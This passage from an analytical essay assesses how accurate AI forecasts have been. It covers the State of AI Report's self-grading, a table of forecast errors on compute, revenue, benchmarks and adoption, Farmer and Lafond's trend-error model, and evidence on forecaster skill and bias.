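Its own breakdown by topic covers only the 59 predictions made up to 2024. The table adds the ten latest verdicts.

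| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Rate with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
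| Other | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The State of AI Report concludes that its one-year predictions are more accurate about what researchers and companies will build than about what investors and governments will do. The table is consistent with that, but most of the groups contain very few predictions. Changing one miss to a hit would raise the score for investment predictions from 38% to 63%.

The report correctly predicted that film studios would use generative AI for visual effects. It wrongly predicted in 2024 that a game built around generative AI would become a breakout success, and in 2025 that such a game would be the most-watched on the streaming site Twitch. Both of these failed predictions, like the one about shopping, concerned whether the public would take up an AI product. This suggests a pattern, but three cases are too few to establish one.

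The report attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That didn't happen, and the report rightly still counts the prediction as a miss, although chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022.

This explanation is a little too generous, since many predictions eventually come true if they have no deadline. Some predictions also got the direction wrong. The report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off in 2025, but it more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. In other cases the report got the trend right but the company wrong, as when it predicted that Apple's research would drive the spread of AI that runs on personal devices.

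### Self-grading without probabilities

Some of the report's verdicts are generous. In 2021 it predicted that an image-recognition model with a tenth of the parameters of the best existing one would match its performance. Google's MaxViT had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.5%, compared with 90.9% for the best existing model, but the report counted the prediction as correct. It also predicted that new audio tools would attract over 100,000 developers, and counted that as correct because two companies each claimed more than a million users, who may not be developers.

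If both of these became partials, the strict hit rate would fall only from 48% to 45%. Other grades are harsh, or at least early. The report predicted that opposition to data centers would sway certain American elections in November 2026, but it published a grade of partial before the vote.

The lack of probabilities is a bigger problem than lenient grading, especially for predictions with several conditions. The shopping prediction required both the retailer's 5% and the $5 billion in advertising. If each had a 30% chance and the two were independent, the whole prediction had a 9% chance. A forecaster who published that probability would have earned an excellent Brier score when the prediction failed. The State of AI Report gave no probability, so its prediction counted as a miss, and readers can't tell whether it was meant as a likely outcome or a long shot.

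Its nine predictions for 2027 have no probabilities either. Two concern rules that agents may need before people trust them with money. In one, Visa or Mastercard decides who is liable for an agent's purchases. In the other, an American state requires businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. Both should be easy to check. The full text of a third is "AGI 2027", with no definition of artificial general intelligence or test for whether it has arrived.

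## The cases compared on one scale

Many of the earlier forecasts had a number, a date and a published outcome, so they can be compared in a table, unlike a prediction such as "AGI 2027".

Ratios are misleading for test scores and other shares because the result depends on whether one counts successes or failures. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was 88%, and the outcome was 80.9%. The error factor is 0.92 for solved problems, which is a small miss, but 1.6 for unsolved problems, where the forecast was 12% and the outcome was 19.1%. The difference is 7.1 percentage points either way, so the table uses percentage points for shares and error factors for everything else. However, percentage points understate differences near 100%.

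"Low" means the forecast was too low. The last column shows the error of a forecast that repeats recent growth. Outcomes for 2026 are the latest figures as of early December.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Error of trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, end of 2024 | Trend only | 1 year | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 | | 0.25, high |
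| Largest training run, end of 2025 | Trend only | 1 year | 2 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | | 2 to 2.5, low |
| Largest training run, end of 2025 | AI 2027 | 8 months | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 0.13, high | 0.4, high |
| Largest training run, end of 2026 | Trend only | 1 year | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^26 | | 0.38, high |
| Cloud companies' capital spending, growth in 2025 | Trend only | 1 year | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold | | about 1 |
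| ChatGPT weekly users, August 2025 | Trend only | 1 year | 440 million | 700 million | | 1.6, low |
| ChatGPT weekly users, end of 2025 | OpenAI's target | Not stated | 1 billion | 0.8 to 0.9 billion | 0.8 to 0.9, high | 0.8 to 0.9, high |
| ChatGPT weekly users, October 2026 | Trend only | 1 year | 2.4 billion | 1.2 billion | | 0.5, high |
| Revenue of three companies, 2025 | AI Digest median | 1 year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9, low | 1.6, low |
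| Revenue of leading company, 2025 | AI 2027 | 9 months | $18 billion | $20 billion | 1.1, low | 1.2, low |
| Revenue of three companies, 2026 | Cotra | 1 year | $110 billion | at least $131 billion | 1.2, low | 0.91, high |
| Revenue of leading company, 2026 | AI 2027 | 20 months | $55 billion | $81 billion | 1.5, low | 1.6, low |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | METR staff | 1 year | 22 hours | about 40 hours | 1.8, low | 1.6, low |
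| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra | 1 year | 24 hours | about 40 hours | 1.7, low | 0.85, high |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, gain in 2026 | Cotra | 1 year | 15 | 20 | 1.3, low | 1.3, low |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, gain in 2026 | Manifold traders | 1 year | 18 | 20 | 1.1, low | 1.3, low |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | AI Digest median | 1 year | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03, low | |
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points, low | |
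| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 10 months | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points, low | |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | AI 2027 | 4 months | 85% | 74.5% | 11 points, high | |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | AI Digest median | 1 year | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points, high | |
| Cybench, 2025 | AI Digest median | 1 year | 62% | 82% | 20 points, low | |
| OSWorld, 2025 | AI Digest median | 1 year | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points, low | |
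| FrontierMath, 2025 | AI Digest median | 1 year | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point, low | |
| FrontierMath, 2026 | Todd | 16 months | 32% | 94% | 62 points, low | |
| FrontierMath, 2026 | Cotra | 1 year | 80% | 94% | 14 points, low | 34 points, low, or 2, high |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 1 year | 14% | at least 33% | at least 19 points, low | |
| Remote Labor Index, 2026 | Manifold traders | 11 months | 30% | 41.3% | 11 points, low | |
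| AI's share of code at Anthropic, 2025 | Amodei | 6 months | 90% | about 50% | 40 points, high | |
| Canadian businesses using AI, 2025 | Their own plans | 1 year | 10.6% | 12.2% | 2 points, low | |
| Canadian businesses using AI, 2026 | Their own plans | 1 year | 14.5% | 19.2% | 5 points, low | 1 point, low |
| US businesses using AI, November 2026 | Their plans, extended | 1 year | 25.3% | 25.0% | 0.3 points, high | |
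| Americans naming technology as top problem, 2025 | AI Digest median | 1 year | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 points, high | |

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that revenue tripled in 2024, both for OpenAI alone and for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The trend forecasts for 2025 revenue assume that it would triple again. The trend forecasts for time horizons assume that they double every four months. The trend forecast shown beside AI 2027's training run starts from Grok 3, the largest known training run when the scenario was published.

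### Judgment and trend

Twelve rows have both a judgment and a trend forecast. The trend was closer in six, the judgment was closer in three, and two were ties. The result for FrontierMath depends on which starting score one uses.

Forecasters more often erred by expecting a slowdown that didn't come than by expecting a speed-up. In six of the twelve rows, the forecaster expected less growth than the trend implied, and all six forecasts were too low, including Cotra's for revenue and time horizons and the Canadian businesses' plans. In four rows, the forecaster expected more growth than the trend implied. Three of those forecasts, AI 2027's two revenue figures and the Manifold traders' index forecast, were closer to the outcome than the trend was. The fourth, AI 2027's training-run forecast, was about eight times too high, the largest error of the twelve.

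This comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters. The 2025 revenue trend starts from $6.4 billion, but the survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion. Tripling the survey's figure gives $14.1 billion, so the median forecast of $16 billion was more accurate than the trend respondents could have calculated. Similarly, both time-horizon judgments would have looked better than a trend based on a seven-month doubling time, and anyone who chooses the four-month figure now does so knowing that it worked.

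### How much error to expect

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how far a trend forecast would be expected to miss even when the trend never changes. They tested their formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer, by making forecasts from past dates using only the data available then.

Let y be the natural logarithm of the quantity. In their basic model, a random walk with drift,

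y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent. A company that unexpectedly doubles its revenue starts the next year from the doubled figure.

The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then adds that estimate to the latest value once for each of the τ years ahead. New shocks accumulate over those years and add τK² to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, and that mistake repeats every year, which adds τ²K²/m. The total is

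K² (τ + τ²/m).

Since the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes, the expected squared error is larger. Measured in units of the estimated K², it is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

With five past changes, this gives 2.4 for one year ahead and 5.6 for two. With unlimited data, it would be 1 and 2.

The formula requires more than three past changes, which many AI series don't have. With three or fewer, the expected squared error is infinite, because a few changes that happen to be similar can make K look far too small. A forecaster can still calculate a range, because the error divided by K√(τ + τ²/m) follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

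Revenue is a good example. The three companies' combined revenue grew about threefold in 2024 and 4.75-fold in 2025. The logarithms of these multiples are 1.10 and 1.56, with an average of 1.33 and an estimated K of 0.325. The forecast for December 2026 is therefore

$30.4 billion × e^1.33 ≈ $115 billion.

A simple formula applied to two years of data gives a range of $66 billion to $199 billion, with a 60% chance of containing the outcome. Cotra's equivalent range, from her 20th to her 80th percentile, was $60 billion to $300 billion, with a median of $110 billion. The formula's median and low end are nearly the same as hers. Both ranges contain the latest figure of $131 billion.

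However, the formula's 90% range, $9 billion to $1.4 trillion, is too wide to be useful. Adding 2026's growth so far, about 4.3-fold, as a third observation would narrow the next forecast's 90% range from a factor of 12 either way to a factor of 2.3.

In Farmer and Lafond's tests, the squared errors were about twice what the basic model predicted, so a typical miss was about 1.4 times as large as predicted, mainly because unusually good years tended to follow one another. They also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. They fitted this relationship in two ways, which give a K of 0.71 or 1.24 for a quantity that grows fivefold a year, so a miss of one standard deviation would be a factor of 2.0 or 3.5. The trend forecasts of training compute missed by a factor of about 2.9 on average, within that range. The comparison is rough because their data are costs and none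 of their technologies improved fivefold a year, but it suggests that missing by a factor of two in a year is normal for something that grows this fast.

### Testing four explanations

An outdated starting figure is the easiest explanation to test, because one can replace the figure and repeat the calculation. Doing so removes about half of the survey's error on both revenue and Cybench. It also improves Cotra's revenue forecast for 2025. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that a friend had put the starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to that figure gives about $23 billion instead of $17 billion and reduces her error factor from 1.8 to 1.3. On SWE-bench Verified, both the starting figure and the forecast were too high. Outdated figures don't explain the errors on training compute or ChatGPT's users, where the trend forecasts started from the right values.

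Time horizons are the clearest case of a change in slope, since replacing the seven-month doubling time with the four-month one reduces the error factor from 2.2 to 0.85. A trend line fitted to the whole record can hide such a change. When METR (2026) revised its tasks, the doubling time over the full period stayed at 196 days, although models since 2024 had improved much faster.

It is harder to tell whether the slope of revenue changed. You and Bye found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion by late August 2026. At that pace, it would have reached almost $200 billion by the end of the year, far above the latest figure of $131 billion. They suggested that the surge might be temporary, caused by coding agents becoming good enough for wide use in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue had slowed after a surge before, growing more than tenfold after ChatGPT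 and GPT-4 came out and then only threefold in 2024. The slowdown since August supports their suggestion, but a few months of data aren't enough to settle the question.

Farmer and Lafond found that more years of data generally improved forecasts, which suggests that the growth rates in their sample were fairly stable. AI series don't show this benefit consistently. A short record gave better forecasts of time horizons, but a longer one gave better forecasts of revenue.

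A ceiling best explains why growth in ChatGPT's users slowed from about threefold a year to 1.5-fold. It might also explain the SWE-bench Verified results, if enough tests were faulty to stop scores near 80%. Some forecasters ignored the ceiling on RE-Bench and predicted average scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates was the highest possible. Forecasters can also expect a ceiling too early. Cotra allowed for slower progress near the top of FrontierMath, but the record passed her forecast of 80% by September.

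Few of the large errors in the table come from changes in how outcomes were measured, mainly because the table uses outcomes with matching definitions where possible. Mixing OpenAI's two accounting methods, or the Census Bureau's old and new wordings, would have produced large, spurious errors. The most likely exception is OSWorld, where changes to the tasks may explain some of the 13-point error.

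### Do the errors share a direction?

Of the 27 forecasts in the table that reflect someone's judgment or plans, 20 were too low. Excluding the three that were almost exact, 18 of 24 were too low. The trend forecasts were split almost evenly, with eight too low and seven too high if we count repeated forecasts once and leave out FrontierMath.

Forecasts in an older tournament showed a similar split between capability and other quantities. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organization, examined 69 forecasts about AI from the website Metaculus. The forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors canceled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations rather than AI, so the computing result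 is weak evidence about training runs.

Forecasts of economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value, were slightly too high in that tournament, though not by a statistically significant amount. Revenue forecasts since then have mostly been too low. This weakens the common view that AI improves quickly on tests but affects the economy slowly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version is that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI quotes him and points out that revenue may be a counterexample.

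Most of the forecasts that were too high required many people to change their behavior. Survey respondents expected more Americans to worry about technology, the State of AI Report expected shoppers to use agents, and Amodei expected programmers everywhere to let AI write their code. Revenue could grow without such a broad change, since much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses and programmers who already wanted the product. The SWE-bench Verified result doesn't fit this pattern. Its starting figure and the benchmark's faulty tests better explain it.

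### Expertise, timelines and forecasting skill

Experts were less surprised by AI progress than superforecasters were in the 2022 tournament, but they had no such advantage across the tournament's questions as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Basic skill or effort clearly helped, but expertise made little difference among people who already had that.

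Combining forecasts helped more, by about one standard deviation. Adding more people may not help much, since Open Philanthropy found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters on questions with 25 to 100 of them.

Forecasts can also differ more within a group than between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. On most questions, experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts.

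Short timelines made no measurable difference to accuracy in the 2025 survey. Three members of the AI Futures Project did well among the 413 ranked forecasters, with Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked eighth among the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced o3. According to the AI Futures Project, its staff did especially well on Cybench and public concern, and each had his worst result on a benchmark where he expected too much progress. These are only the staff who agreed to publish their names with their forecasts, so the group's average could be lower.

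There is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one contest to another. Peter Wildeford, who regularly places near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th in the same survey. He is only one example, though, and Epoch AI named him because he was already well known.

Respondents were also worse at judging their uncertainty about revenue than about benchmarks. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual revenue, compared with 70% to 87% on the five benchmarks. OpenAI's 20% revenue shortfall in late 2026 shows that inside knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy.

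### Why the table is weaker than it looks

The table has 33 rows, but most of them concern just two years, 2025 and 2026. Better coding agents raised benchmark scores, time horizons and Anthropic's revenue at the same time, so these rows partly record the same surprise. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ, they contain as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 27 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about three. The 0.3 is an illustration, since nobody has enough data to measure the true figure.

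Using different forecasting methods doesn't remove this problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extrapolate a technology's cost over time with forecasts based on how much of it manufacturers have produced. When one method's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

The forecasters also chose to take part, so their errors may not be typical. The LEAP experts' much lower forecasts suggest that a broader group would have underestimated progress by more.

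Forecasts missing from this comparison could change the results in either direction. Nobody can grade the survey's forecast of OpenAI's persuasion rating or, so far, Gartner's 40% prediction. Cotra, Steinhardt and the AI Futures Project published their mistakes, but a company whose bold prediction failed has little reason to do the same. If failed predictions of rapid change go unreported more often than failed cautious ones, the true share of forecasts that were too low is smaller than 20 in 27.
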